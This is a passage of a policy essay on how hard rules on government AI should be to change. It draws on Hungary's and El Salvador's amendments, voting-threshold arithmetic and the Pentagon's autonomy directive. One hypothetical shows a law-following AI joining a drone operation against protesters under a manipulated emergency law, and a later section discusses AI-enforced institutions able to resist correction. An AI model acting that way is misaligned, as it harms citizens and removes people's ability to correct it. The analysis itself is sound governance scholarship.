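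El Salvador's outgoing assembly approved a change to Article 248, the constitution's amendment rule, at the end of April 2024, and the new assembly ratified it in January 2025. This met the old rule's requirement that two assemblies vote on an amendment, but voters had no chance to react to the proposal because the election took place in February 2024, before the first vote. After the change, a single assembly could both approve and ratify an amendment, provided three-quarters of its members voted to ratify.

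The new rule required a larger majority than the old one, but it was much weaker. Nuevas Ideas already held nine-tenths of the seats, so it could easily reach three-quarters, and it had removed the requirement that did constrain it, the wait for the next assembly. Amnesty International's *El Salvador constitutional reform without consultation put human rights at risk* (2025) adds that the change left the public far less time to take part.

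The assembly used the new rule on 31 July 2025, when it voted 57 to 3 to approve changes that Ana Figueroa of Nuevas Ideas had proposed to five articles (AP, 2025). The amendments allow a president to stand for re-election without limit, lengthen the term from five years to six and abolish the second round of presidential elections. They also shorten Bukele's current term by two years, so that he can stand under the new rules in 2027 (International IDEA, *El Salvador*, 2025).

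An amendment still had to appear in the official gazette between approval and ratification. El Salvador Now's *Nuevas Ideas relied on Diario Oficial certifications to ratify constitutional amendments* (2025) reports that Christian Guevara, the Nuevas Ideas leader in the assembly, cited numbered certificates from the gazette and asked members to ratify the text within hours of approving it. EFE's *El Salvador Approves Indefinite Presidential Re-Election, Backed by Bukele-Controlled Legislature* (2025) reports that the assembly waived its usual procedure and did not study the proposal. Olmedo's *From Term Limits to No Limits* objects to more than the haste, arguing that the constitution did not allow presidential alternation to be amended at all.

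### The common sequence

The two governments took broadly the same steps, although not in the same order.

| Step | Hungary | El Salvador |
|---|---|---|
| Win the formal majority | 68% of seats in 2010 | Two-thirds of seats in 2021, nine-tenths in 2024 |
| Replace or bypass the approvers | New ways of choosing judges, four extra seats on the Constitutional Court | Dismissal of the constitutional judges and attorney general |
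| Loosen the amendment rule | Repeal of the four-fifths clause | Ratification by the same assembly |
| Rewrite definitions and exceptions | New meanings for "public funds" and emergency | A new reading of the ban on re-election |
| Block the way back | Cardinal laws, long terms, budget veto | No second round in which a divided opposition could unite |

Changes to definitions get less attention than the other steps. In 2020 Fidesz put a definition of "public funds" into the constitution. Digi24's *Parlamentul ungar a votat modificarea Constituției, pentru demiterea președintelui țării* reports that the next government repealed it, arguing that it had unjustifiably narrowed the term and restricted freedom of information. The definition had left the right to information about public money formally in place but reduced the amount of money it covered.

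In May 2022 Fidesz amended the emergency clause of Hungary's constitution so that the government could declare a "state of danger", and rule by decree, because of a war in a neighbouring country. Hungary did have refugees from the war in Ukraine to shelter, but the government also used its decree powers for other purposes, such as imposing special taxes on banks and energy companies.

### A hypothetical: redefining "domestic emergency"

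In an invented case, a statute bars a country's government from using armed autonomous systems on its own territory, except in a "domestic emergency". The statute defines this as an invasion or an armed uprising, and a commission of five retired judges must confirm that one exists. Any change to the statute needs the commission's consent and two parliamentary votes, six months apart, each with a two-thirds majority.

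A party wins 51% of the vote and 68% of the seats. An ordinary law sets the commissioners' retirement age, so parliament lowers it to 70, and three of the five have to leave. The party appoints their successors. Nobody entrenched the amendment rule itself, so parliament abolishes the rule's six-month gap in a single vote after a minister complains that it delayed an urgent correction.

Parliament then widens the definition of "domestic emergency" to include "serious disruption of critical infrastructure or of the work of government". The minister cites a real cyberattack that shut down several hospitals and was not covered by the old definition. The wording of the ban stays the same, so someone who reads only the ban would think the law had not changed.

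A year later the president postpones an election. Strikers close two ports and demonstrators surround a ministry. The president declares an emergency, the commission confirms it by three votes to two, and the army sends armed drones over the crowd. An AI system trained to obey the law checks the statute and the declaration, finds both valid and takes part in the operation. Parliament then raises the threshold for changing the statute to three-quarters, so that a later government with a two-thirds majority cannot restore the old definition.

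Each step in the story resembles something Hungary or El Salvador did, but neither did it to a rule on AI. There is no well-documented case of a government taking all of these steps to loosen an AI rule, perhaps because so few of those rules are entrenched. For example, the U.S. Department of Defense could rewrite its weapons directive without any of the preliminary steps.

### What happened when Fidesz lost

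Hungary's election on 12 April 2026 tested Fidesz's attempt to make its changes hard to reverse. *Magyar's Constitutional Moment* (Sadurski, 2026) reports that Péter Magyar's new party, Tisza, won 54% of the vote and 70% of the seats. In 2022 the same share of the vote had given Fidesz about 68% of the seats. The electoral system again turned a narrow majority of votes into a two-thirds majority of seats, this time for Fidesz's opponents.

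In June Hungary's parliament voted 135 to 50, with six abstentions, to limit prime ministers to eight years in office, according to Republika's *Унгарскиот парламент го ограничи максималниот мандат на премиерот на осум години*. The limit counts every term since 1990, so it bars Orbán immediately and will eventually bar Magyar too.

The larger Seventeenth Amendment followed on 13 July, passing 139 to 6 while Fidesz boycotted the vote. It removed President Tamás Sulyok, whom Fidesz had chosen, and brought back a retirement age of 70 that ended the terms of four of the 15 Constitutional Court judges. The court regained its power to review tax and budget laws, and the Budget Council lost its veto. In August parliament elected a new president, András Baka, a judge whom Orbán's government had dismissed.

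The amendment also cut the number of subjects that need cardinal laws, which require a two-thirds majority. *Orbán meg akarta kötni a következő tíz kormány kezét* (Molnár, 2026) quotes the official reasoning that the requirement unnecessarily restricts smaller democratic majorities. It still covers electoral law, the status of the president and the working of the Constitutional Court, because the government considers them essential to a stable constitutional democracy. It no longer covers taxation, farmland sales or the use of the flag and coat of arms. This distinction is sensible because voters can still remove the people who made a mistaken law on farmland.

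Entrenchment can still work. Parliament has 199 members, so an amendment needs 133 votes, and this one passed with six to spare. With seven fewer votes, Tisza would still have had a comfortable majority for ordinary laws, but Fidesz's cardinal laws, president and judges would all have stayed. In 2022, von Bogdandy and Spieker looked for a legal way around the cardinal laws because they expected that an opposition victory might fall short of two-thirds.

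Some people who share Tisza's aims have criticized its methods. In its *Opinion on the Draft Seventeenth Amendment to the Fundamental Law of Hungary* (2026), the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group, points out that the government allowed five days for public comment, although Hungarian law requires at least eight even for an ordinary bill. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) objects that the plan to remove the president and the head of the Constitutional Court lacked due process. Gizińska calls it a paradox that Tisza relies on fast, ad hoc constitutional changes much like those critics long attacked Fidesz for making, and warns that any later government with a two-thirds majority could follow the precedent.

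Tisza has promised a new constitution with wide consultation. Origo's *Magyar Péter több fontos bejelentést tett a kormányülés előtt* (2026) reports that in early December the government was about to publish a bill on the procedure for drafting it. Magyar has also spoken of a referendum, which would give his opponents some influence over the result. *Ráéghet az alkotmányozás ígérete Magyar Péterékre* (2026), in the Fidesz-leaning newspaper Magyar Nemzet, calculates that a valid referendum needs just over 4 million voters, whereas Tisza won 3.3 million votes in April. A boycott could therefore block the new constitution if Tisza failed to win over voters beyond its own supporters.

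### Who decides what counts as abuse

Both Hungarian parties now accuse each other of abusing the constitution, and Fidesz calls the Seventeenth Amendment "constitutional revenge". Critics of Landau's concept can fairly ask who should decide between them, since a reformer who removes loyalists from a captured court looks at first much like an autocrat who packs an independent one. Scheppele's warning sign doesn't settle the question, because within three months of taking office Magyar had gone after the president, senior judges and several other institutions that could check him.

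Landau's test, which asks whether a change makes the people in power harder to remove or check, is more useful here, provided it is applied to each clause separately. Giving the Constitutional Court back its power over budgets makes the government easier to check. Having fewer cardinal laws lets the next government, even a Fidesz one, govern with an ordinary majority. But the amendment also bars anyone who has served 12 years in parliament from standing again, and Gizińska finds that this excludes 22 of Fidesz's 52 members. In *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments*, Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek (2026) call this restriction the most problematic provision because it hurts the opposition far more than the governing party and has little to do with restoring the rule of law.

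President Sulyok's removal is harder to judge. Nóra Chronowski, a constitutional lawyer, defends it as an exceptional measure in Verfassungsblog's *The New Constitutional Amendment and the Removal of the President* (2026). She argues that Sulyok had signed earlier attacks on rights without comment and objected only when his own job was at risk. Magyar had also promised voters at a rally in March that he would remove the "puppets" if he won two-thirds, and he mentioned Sulyok by name, according to Telex's *Hungarian president signs amendment to Fundamental Law ending his mandate* (2026).

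Fazekas and colleagues also think the removal could be justified, but they complain that the government barely gave reasons. They want the opposition to have a real part in choosing new Constitutional Court judges. This standard seems better, because a governing party that replaces the other side's loyalists with people it alone has chosen may only be capturing the institution again.

Another objection is that the label protects any existing limit, along with the preferences of the people who wrote it. Bukele replied to his critics in August 2025 that most developed countries let voters re-elect a head of government indefinitely. He has a point about the rule taken by itself. But most of those countries have parliamentary systems, where members can dismiss a prime minister at any time, and El Salvador lifted its term limit after the governing party had replaced the judges and the attorney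 general. Whether a rule is dangerous depends on the rest of the constitution, so a checklist of forbidden amendments would work badly.

Although a large majority wanted Bukele to stay in 2024, an abusive amendment still harms voters who may change their minds later. An election at the end of each term could have measured his support again.

The critics' worry about misuse has some basis. According to Landau's CV at FSU College of Law, Chile's Constitutional Tribunal cited his work in December 2020 when it struck down a temporary amendment that would have let people withdraw pension savings early. The amendment may have been unwise, but it kept nobody in power, and it is hard to see how it would count as abusive under Dixon and Landau's own test. Courts elsewhere have stopped some abusive amendments, and Landau and Dixon have written about other courts that aided such changes.

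The concept also doesn't cover the other means leaders can turn to when they lack the votes for an amendment. De Sa e Silva's *Autocratic Legalism 2.0* describes a project that tested the idea in Brazil, India and South Africa. Brazil's former president Jair Bolsonaro never had a dependable majority for amending the constitution in his own favour, and relied heavily on decrees and appointments.

Outside bodies can offer a less partisan judgement, though they usually can't enforce it. Sulyok asked the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisers on constitutional law, whether his removal met European standards. On 29 October, about three months after Sulyok left office, Fidesz gave the commission's visiting delegation a legal analysis of the amendment (Ancsy, 2026, *A Fidesz-frakció a Velencei Bizottság delegációjával találkozott Budapesten*).

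## Weighing protection against the cost of mistaken rules

Hungary's two-thirds requirement did not stop Fidesz in 2010, and in 2026 it came within seven votes of preserving much of what Fidesz had built. A rule that makes change difficult protects whatever is in force, whether or not it deserves protection. In *Federalist* No. 43 (1788), James Madison defended the US Constitution's amendment procedure as a guard against making the Constitution too easy to change and equally against "that extreme difficulty, which might perpetuate its discovered faults". He gave no method for weighing the two dangers.

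### The case for binding the future

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens without steering his ship onto the rocks, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore his later orders. The political theorist Jon Elster used the story in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) to explain precommitment, in which someone who expects to be tempted removes an option in advance. On this view, a constitution lets a people protect its calm decisions from those it might make in a panic.

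The comparison fits some rules on government AI well. A legislature that bans armed autonomous systems from its own streets can predict that it will want to lift the ban after a terrorist attack, and that it may regret doing so. The comparison works much less well for a rule on how long engineers must test a drone, because a later legislature that wants to change that rule will most likely want to because it has learned something.

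Elster later thought he had pushed the comparison too far. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he pointed out that people who write constitutions often want to bind others, such as their opponents, and that a society usually has nobody outside it to enforce the limits it sets on itself. Fidesz's cardinal laws are closer to binding opponents than to Ulysses binding himself.

In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988), Stephen Holmes offered a different defence, arguing that constitutional rules give a people abilities as well as limits, much as grammar lets people say things they otherwise couldn't. Until some rule settles who votes and how officials count the votes, there is no majority to follow. This argument supports entrenching the limits on AI that keep later elections meaningful, such as a ban on searching the opposition's private messages, but not rules on how agencies buy software.

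Madison also valued stability for its own sake. In *Federalist* No. 49 he warned that constant appeals to the public to revise the constitution would deprive the government of the respect that comes with age. This argument has little force for AI so far, because hardly any of the rules are old enough to have earned that respect.

### The rights of the living

Thomas Jefferson took the other side in a letter to Madison from Paris in September 1789. He argued that the earth belongs to the living and that the dead have no right to govern it. He calculated from mortality tables that most adults alive at any moment would be dead about 19 years later, and concluded that every constitution and law should lapse after that time.

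Jefferson expected critics to reply that a power to repeal laws would work just as well as having them expire. He thought this was true only if a majority could always get its way fairly and easily, and he named obstacles such as unequal representation, bribery and factions that capture the legislature. Madison answered in February 1790 that if laws expired on a fixed date, people would be unsure of their property as the date approached. He added that the dead leave improvements as well as rules, and that people who enjoy those improvements can fairly inherit some of the obligations.

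19 years is probably too long for AI rules. The technology a rule describes can change several times within a generation, so the rule may become mistaken while most of the people who chose it are still alive. In that case, Jefferson's argument that one generation shouldn't bind the next matters less than his argument that laws are hard to repeal.

Jeremy Waldron attacked the Ulysses comparison in *Law and Disagreement* (1999). Ulysses knows that the Sirens will drive him mad, but citizens who want to change a constitutional right are usually sane and disagree with other sane people. Waldron imagines Bridget, who wavers over religion, settles on one faith, and gives a friend the keys to her theological library with orders never to return them. Months later her doubts come back and she asks for the keys. If the friend refuses, he sides with her earlier view while she is still undecided.

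Many disputes about military AI look like Bridget's. Informed people disagree about whether autonomous weapons would kill more civilians than frightened soldiers do, and the evidence will change. Waldron's argument is less convincing when an amendment would stop later disagreement from counting, for example by letting a government use AI to monitor its critics before the next election. He answers that people also disagree about what democracy requires, and nobody should place their own view beyond a vote. That's fair, but the side that loses a vote on such an amendment may not get another vote.

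Melissa Schwartzberg's *Democracy and Legal Change* (2007) treats the power to revise laws as central to democracy, because people make mistakes. She also argues that entrenching a law often shifts the power to change it from legislators to judges, who alter it by interpreting it. If the US rules on autonomous weapons were entrenched, the interpreters would mostly be Pentagon lawyers, since so few people could bring a case. If the government used law-following AI, some of the interpreting would pass to the model and the people who train it. Schwartzberg's objection applies to almost any entrenched AI rule with vague wording.

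### An expected-loss formula

None of these writers shows how much protection a given rule should have. A simple formula at least sets out what the answer depends on:

**Loss = (rate of abusive attempts × chance one passes × harm) + (rate at which rules become mistaken × chance a correction is blocked × harm per year × years of delay)**

Each half gives an expected harm per year. If a rule is harder to change, usually because the voting threshold is higher, an abusive amendment is less likely to pass, but a correction is more likely to fail and usually takes longer. The numbers below are invented.

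| Term | Easy to change | Hard to change |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive attempts per year | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Chance one passes | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Harm if it passes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Rules becoming mistaken per year | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Chance a correction is blocked | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Harm per year from a mistaken rule | 10 | 10 |
| Years of delay | 2 | 15 |
| **Expected loss per year** | **40.4** | **34** |

Here the harder rule is slightly better. But if a mistaken rule does 20 units of harm a year instead of 10, the easier rule is clearly better, with a loss of 40.8 compared with 58 for the harder rule. Halving the rate of abusive attempts also makes the easier rule better.

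The terms in the first half are the hardest to estimate. Historians can count abusive constitutional amendments, but there are almost no cases involving entrenched AI rules. The rate of attempts also depends on the amendment rule, since leaders are more likely to attempt changes they expect to succeed. The chance of success can jump after a single election. The harm might range from a few hundred wrongful arrests to the end of free elections. Nobody knows how likely the worst outcome is, and the average harm depends mostly on that probability.

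Mistakes leave more evidence. Researchers can count how often a government corrects its rules and how long each correction takes after the first complaints, although this misses mistakes that nobody notices. Six of the ten military AI officials whom the GAO surveyed said their teams had identified risks in using their projects in the field, according to NPR coverage carried by WSKG. The Senate committee's draft defence bill would set up a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, the Arms Control Association reports. This repository would help researchers estimate how often the rules go wrong, and might also help governments fix them sooner.

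The formula leaves out the possibility that officials may waive a mistaken rule they can't change. Waivers reduce the harm in the formula's second half but give leaders another way around good rules. The formula also leaves out how long an abusive amendment lasts, which affects how much harm it does. A high threshold makes such an amendment last longer once it has passed, which is partly why some of Fidesz's changes survived for 15 years.

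### Paying extra to avoid what cannot be undone

The formula also treats reparable and irreparable harm alike. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied this problem in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), using the development of wild land as their example. Building on a valley destroys the wilderness permanently, while preserving it leaves people free to build later. If they expect to learn more about what the valley is worth, that freedom has a value of its own, now usually called option value.

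Suppose a government considers lifting a ban on some use of AI. Lifting it has a 95% chance of doing no harm and bringing a benefit of 10 a year, and a 5% chance of causing a permanent loss of 1,000. A year of study would show which outcome to expect. Waiting gives up an expected 9.5 in benefits and avoids an expected loss of 50, so the government should wait. If it could repair the damage for 20, waiting would avoid an expected loss of only 1, and it should lift the ban now.

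A government should accept some delay and some mistaken rules when the alternative is a small chance of permanent damage. The case for delay depends on people learning something in the meantime. If nobody studies the question while a ban is in place, the ban only postpones the benefit.

How strongly to protect a rule also depends on how permanent the damage from a mistake would be. Hungary's voters eventually removed Fidesz, but AI that replaced disobedient soldiers and officials could make the next such government much harder to remove. Preserving the ability to change course later is therefore a reason to strongly protect limits on AI that could keep a leader in power. By contrast, a bad rule on translation software would do minor harm that the next administration could fix.

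### When AI enforces the mistaken rule

This reasoning assumes that people can repair a mistaken rule later, and AI enforcement may make that harder. Human officials often soften bad rules by ignoring an obsolete law or finding a reason to approve an application they are supposed to refuse. A system that applies every rule as written does not do this, so a mistaken rule does more harm per year than it would under human officials.

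Australia's Robodebt scheme had this effect, though it used simple automation rather than modern AI. From 2016 the government calculated welfare debts by spreading people's yearly income evenly over the year, and staff did much less checking than before. The method gave wrong answers for people with irregular work, and the government wrongly demanded money from more than 400,000 people.

Strict enforcement can also expose a bad rule. President Ulysses Grant said at his 1869 inauguration that he knew no better way to get a bad law repealed than to enforce it strictly. Robodebt's victims did complain early and loudly, but the government kept using the method until late 2019, even though it needed no special majority to drop it.

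In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence, AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do, could make an institution last for millions of years. Human institutions drift because their members die, change their minds or forget what the founders meant. Digital systems can store exact copies of themselves in many places, compare them and restore any that have changed. They could also keep a detailed record of the founders' goals and work out what those goals imply in cases the founders never imagined.

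The argument has demanding conditions. The builders must be able to give the AI the goals they intend, and the institution must be strong enough to defeat anyone who wants to change it. The paper finds this feasible but does not claim that it will happen. William MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) develops the idea and argues that AI-enforced institutions are one of several ways decisions this century could have permanent effects.

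*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), by Tianyi Qiu and colleagues, describes a feedback loop in which language models learn from what people write, people absorb the models' answers, and later models learn from the result. The researchers found sustained drops in the diversity of what users discussed after new GPT versions were released. This is suggestive, though other things may have changed at the same time. If the effect is real, officials who rely on a model to review a rule may be slower to notice the rule's flaws.

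Today's government AI is far from being an institution that can defend itself. Agencies replace their models often, and operators can rewrite a system prompt within hours. An agent that looks up the current law would also stop enforcing a mistaken statute on the day of its repeal. Permanent lock-in becomes a serious risk if a government builds a rule into systems that nobody can replace and gives those systems the power to resist correction. Both errors are then irreversible, so option value no longer favours making rules harder to change but favours whichever choice leaves people more able to change course. That would usually rule out giving an AI system such power.

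### How the Pentagon's definitions have aged

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons shows how quickly an ordinary AI rule can become outdated. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the last published revision changed little, and by 2026 specialists were arguing that the directive's definitions no longer matched how armed forces choose targets.

The directive distinguishes autonomous weapons, which select targets themselves, from semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The U.S. Department of Defense exempts most semi-autonomous weapons from senior review. Suppose that software combines the feeds from hundreds of sensors, ranks the possible targets and assigns a drone to each, and an operator approves the list in a few seconds. The drones count as semi-autonomous because an operator formally selected their targets,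 even though the software did most of the selecting.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, argues that such software should count as a weapon system if it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. They point out that the directive's test already depends on who selects the target, but people still apply it to the drone or missile. This matters because in March 2026 the Pentagon made the Maven Smart System, a program for intelligence and targeting, central to its effort to connect the services' networks.

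Tan wants clearer definitions in the directive, but not an overhaul. In his best example, a brigade launches a drone swarm against a particular formation of enemy tanks that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. The directive doesn't make clear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one, or whether that would go beyond what the operator chose. Tan also finds no obvious category for AI agents that plan operations and propose courses of action to commanders.

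NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive doesn't cover the use and testing of AI. That seems too strong, since the directive's 2023 text requires a new review when the algorithms in an autonomous weapon change substantially. The gap is mainly in software outside the weapon. An earlier CSIS analysis noted that the directive also exempts cyber weapons, so a definition that covered such software would need to specify where that exemption ends.

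Bondar and Mande are right about the gap, but one version of their proposal would cover any agent in the military whose actions can lead to death or destruction, which might include software that plans fuel deliveries. Senior officials couldn't review all of that carefully and would probably start granting waivers. The Pentagon told the reporters behind an investigation carried by NDTV that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. If so, a wider definition would place little burden on it today.

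The directive's vaguest phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", has lasted since 2012, while the more precise definitions have started to fail. The Senate committee's draft would put the phrase into statute and require systems to let operators supervise them, intervene and take manual control, and to keep records of how they selected targets. These requirements describe what people must be able to do, so they should suit new technology better than categories of weapon. Congress was still negotiating the final bill in late November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. If Congress also copied the present definitions into the statute, fixing them would take another act of Congress, but leaving them to the Pentagon would let it narrow the statute by redefining its terms.

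### The objection that slow rules lose wars

Military leaders worry most about the harm that mistaken rules can do. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports that Hegseth complained in September that warfare now changes faster than the procedures behind it. The revised US targeting doctrine warns that the speed of future war and adversaries' progress in AI may require fully autonomous systems.

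The war in Ukraine provides some support for the objection. Bondar and Mande estimate that drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides, and that a single small attack drone can need a team of three to six people. Jamming can cut the link between drone and pilot, so an army whose drones can finish a mission alone has an advantage. A rule that forbade such drones and took ten years to correct could lead to many soldiers' deaths. Bondar and Mande add that Russia learns from every engagement while the United States deliberates. They somewhat overstate the gap, since they describe Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems but also write that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone.

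Much of the delay that commanders complain about, however, comes from approvals under the rules, and a government can speed those up without loosening the rules. Hegseth's own policy on weapons that shoot down drones is an attempt to do this. According to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, officials must treat delay as an operational risk, reuse earlier test results and generally finish legal reviews within ten days. Approval of tested systems should take days or weeks instead of months. The policy does not change the existing rules on operational use.

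The policy may still weaken those reviews. An official who refuses a request must document the reasons and send them to a task force, which makes approval the easier choice. The policy also needed correction almost at once. Vincent (2026) reported on the new version in November in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. A department can fix its own memo that quickly, which is a good reason to keep technical instructions at the department level.

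Speed also matters much less for some rules than for others. Bondar and Mande want the military to start experimenting with autonomy in its own training and exercises, and strict limits on live use would not prevent that. An army under missile attack may need a new rule on targeting within weeks, but a country seems unlikely to lose a war because its government had to wait a year before using AI to search its own legislators' messages.

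## Supermajorities and multiple approving bodies

The usual way to make a rule harder to change is to require more people to agree. A constitution might require amendments to win two-thirds of the vote in one chamber, or a simple majority in each of two. Economists and political scientists have studied both methods for decades, mostly as applied to constitutions, and much of what they found also applies to rules for government AI.

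### The two costs of a voting threshold

In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock ask how large a majority a self-interested person would want to require if they didn't know which side of future votes they would be on. They describe two costs. External costs are what the person expects to lose when other people make decisions against their interests. These fall as more people have to agree, and reach zero at unanimity, when nobody can act without the person's consent. Decision-making costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, and these rise with the number of people required. The person would choose the threshold where the total of the two costs is lowest.

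Decision-making costs climb steeply near unanimity. If five votes out of nine are enough, the others can ignore a member who makes exorbitant demands and turn to someone else. If all nine are needed, any member can block the decision, so each has a reason to hold out for more. Buchanan and Tullock also count the lost value of agreements that the group never reaches. For a rule on government AI, these would include corrections that everyone except one holdout supports, so the two curves roughly match the two halves of the expected-loss formula.

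According to the chapter *The Costs of Decision-Making*, dictatorship would be the best rule if only the effort of deciding mattered. The chapter *The Rule of Unanimity* concludes that a rational person would always want unanimous consent if that effort were negligible. The Pentagon's weapons directive is close to the dictatorial extreme, since a deputy secretary can rewrite it alone.

The best voting threshold depends on what is being decided. Buchanan and Tullock expect people to want near unanimity for decisions that could take away basic human or property rights, and a much lower threshold for most ordinary government business. They give simple majority no special status and see little reason to prefer 51% to 49%.

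The theory depends heavily on people not knowing which side they will be on. Buchanan and Tullock admit that it has little relevance where one lasting coalition already dominates. A party that expects to control the government's AI for the next decade knows which side it will be on, so it has good reason to want a low threshold.

### An example with nine approvers

The trade-off is easier to see with numbers, though the inputs here are invented. Suppose that nine approvers vote on every proposed change to a rule on government AI. Each backs an abusive change with probability 0.3 and a needed correction with probability 0.8, and they make up their minds independently. The chance that a proposal gets at least *k* votes is then

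**P(at least *k* votes) = Σ C(9, *j*) × *p*^*j* × (1 − *p*)^(9 − *j*), summed from *j* = *k* to 9**

where *p* is the probability that one approver says yes and C(9, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* approvers out of nine.

| Votes needed | Abusive change passes | Needed correction fails | Abusive change passes if four approvers are loyal to the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.099 | 0.020 | 0.83 |
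| 6 | 0.025 | 0.086 | 0.47 |
| 7 | 0.004 | 0.262 | 0.16 |
| 8 | 0.0004 | 0.564 | 0.03 |

If abusive proposals and needed corrections come up equally often, requiring six votes instead of five lowers the probability of an abusive change by 0.074 and raises the probability of a blocked correction by 0.066. Six is therefore better as long as an abusive change does at least 0.9 times as much harm as a blocked correction. Seven is better than six only if an abusive change is at least about 8.4 times as harmful, because requiring a seventh vote blocks many more corrections. Eight becomes the best choice when an abusive change is more than about 78 times as harmful.

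A change that ended free elections could easily be 78 times as bad as an outdated rule on testing drones. The arithmetic can therefore justify requiring a near-unanimous vote to change a few rules, even though approvers would then block more than half of the needed corrections. For most rules, it supports requiring six or seven votes. If abusive proposals are ten times rarer than needed corrections, all these ratios are ten times higher.

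The last column shows the chances if the leader has appointed four of the nine members, who back whatever the leader proposes. With six votes required, the leader needs only two of the other five, and the chance that an abusive change passes rises from 0.025 to 0.47. Each loyal appointment roughly doubles that chance. Even with seven votes required, a panel with four loyalists is more likely to pass an abusive change than an independent panel that needs only five.

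Raising the threshold in response makes it easier for the leader's appointees to stop corrections the leader dislikes. If a change needs six of nine votes, four loyalists can block it, and if it needs eight, two can.

Who appoints the approvers can therefore matter more than how many of them must agree, and the appointment rule needs at least as much protection as the threshold. Staggered terms offer limited protection, because a leader who fills one seat each year has four loyalists after four years. It would be safer to divide the appointments among bodies that the leader doesn't control, or to require the opposition's consent. The influence gained through appointments may help explain why governing parties in Hungary and El Salvador both changed who sat on the courts early on.

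The calculation also assumes that approvers vote independently. If all nine always voted the same way, an abusive change would pass with probability 0.3 whether the rule required five votes or nine. Members of one party often come close to voting this way. So would nine officials who held the signing keys for updates to a military AI model, if they all took orders from the same person.

### Adding a second approving body

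Suppose instead that a second panel of nine, appointed by someone other than the leader, also has to approve each change, and that each panel needs only five votes. Even if the leader has four loyalists on the first panel, an abusive change passes with probability 0.08. A needed correction fails with probability 0.04, provided the loyalists judge it on its merits. This is much better than one panel with a threshold of six, mainly because the leader has no loyalists on the second panel.

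Buchanan and Tullock make a similar argument about parliaments in *The Bicameral Legislature*, a later chapter of their book. They imagine 39,601 voters arranged in a square of 199 rows and 199 columns, with each row electing a member of one chamber and each column a member of the other. With only one chamber, 10,000 voters could control it by forming a bare majority in a bare majority of the districts. With two chambers, a determined minority typically needs about 17,500 voters to put together a deal that serves it. A single chamber would need a seven-eighths majority rule to require as much support. But two chambers hardly slow down a proposal that most people back about equally strongly, because it would usually have a majority in both.

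The result depends on the two bodies being chosen differently. If they are chosen on much the same basis, Buchanan and Tullock see "little excuse" for having both. Brunell and Feld (2012) reworked the analysis and agreed that a given coalition is less likely to control two chambers than one. But they also found that when some voters care about an issue much more than others, deals between members of different chambers can make minority control of policy more likely. A second chamber may therefore be weaker protection against an intense minority than the original chapter suggests.

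Political scientists use the term "veto player" for anyone who must agree to a change before it can happen, and *An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity* applies the idea to constitutional amendments. Counting the bodies named in a constitution can mislead, because two chambers controlled by one party may act as a single veto player. Mussel, in *Consensus or Deadlock at the Last Gate*, argues that the number of veto players depends on the party system as well as the voting rule, which helps explain why some countries with demanding amendment rules still amend their constitutions regularly. El Salvador's three-quarters requirement, for example, gave no party except the ruling one a veto.

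Governments have the most reason to get rid of a second approving body when it restrains them most. Ganghof and Eppner (2016) studied institutions such as upper houses with an absolute veto, which Denmark and Sweden abolished and Australia and Germany kept. They found that governments are more likely to weaken or abolish a restrictive veto body unless its membership consistently resembles that of the other chamber.

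A rule gets locked in when too many bodies can veto changes to it. *The Constructive Unamendability of the U.S. Constitution* describes how a constitution can become practically impossible to amend, even though its text allows amendments, because a proposal has to get past so many separate institutions. A rule on military AI that could be amended only with the consent of both chambers, the president, a court and an independent commission might become just as hard to change, even if nobody intended that.

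### Whether harder procedures reduce amendments

In *Toward a Theory of Constitutional Amendment* (1994), the political scientist Donald Lutz compared the constitutions of 50 US states and 32 countries. He scored each amendment procedure by adding up the difficulty of its steps. Constitutions with harder procedures tended to be amended less often, and longer constitutions more often. Rosalind Dixon recalls in the National Constitution Center's *Amendment Reform Transcript* that Lutz ranked the US Constitution as the second most difficult to amend, after Yugoslavia's.

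Tom Ginsburg and James Melton challenged this kind of finding in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014). They studied 790 past and present constitutions and found that no feature of the amendment procedure had a statistically significant effect on how often countries amended them. They found a better predictor in "amendment culture", meaning people's shared attitudes about whether amending a constitution is desirable. They measured it by how often a country had amended its previous constitution.

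*The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* points out that that measure makes the American culture of amendment look fossilised, because nobody ever amended the previous US constitution, the Articles of Confederation. Tsebelis (2021), in *Constitutional Rigidity Matters*, objects more generally that when researchers use past amendment rates to predict present ones, the past rates absorb much of the effect of everything else, including the amendment rules. He also objects to including dictatorships, where rulers can ignore the constitution.

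Tsebelis studied 94 democracies using an index that mostly adds up the majorities required to amend each constitution. Greece needs three-fifths in one parliament and then a simple majority in the next after an election, so it scores 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. The average score is 0.88, and the average country amends its constitution about once every four years. He found that when the index is one standard deviation higher, amendments are about a third of a standard deviation less frequent. The effect is modest, and the index alone explains only about 11% of the differences between countries in how often they amend their constitutions.

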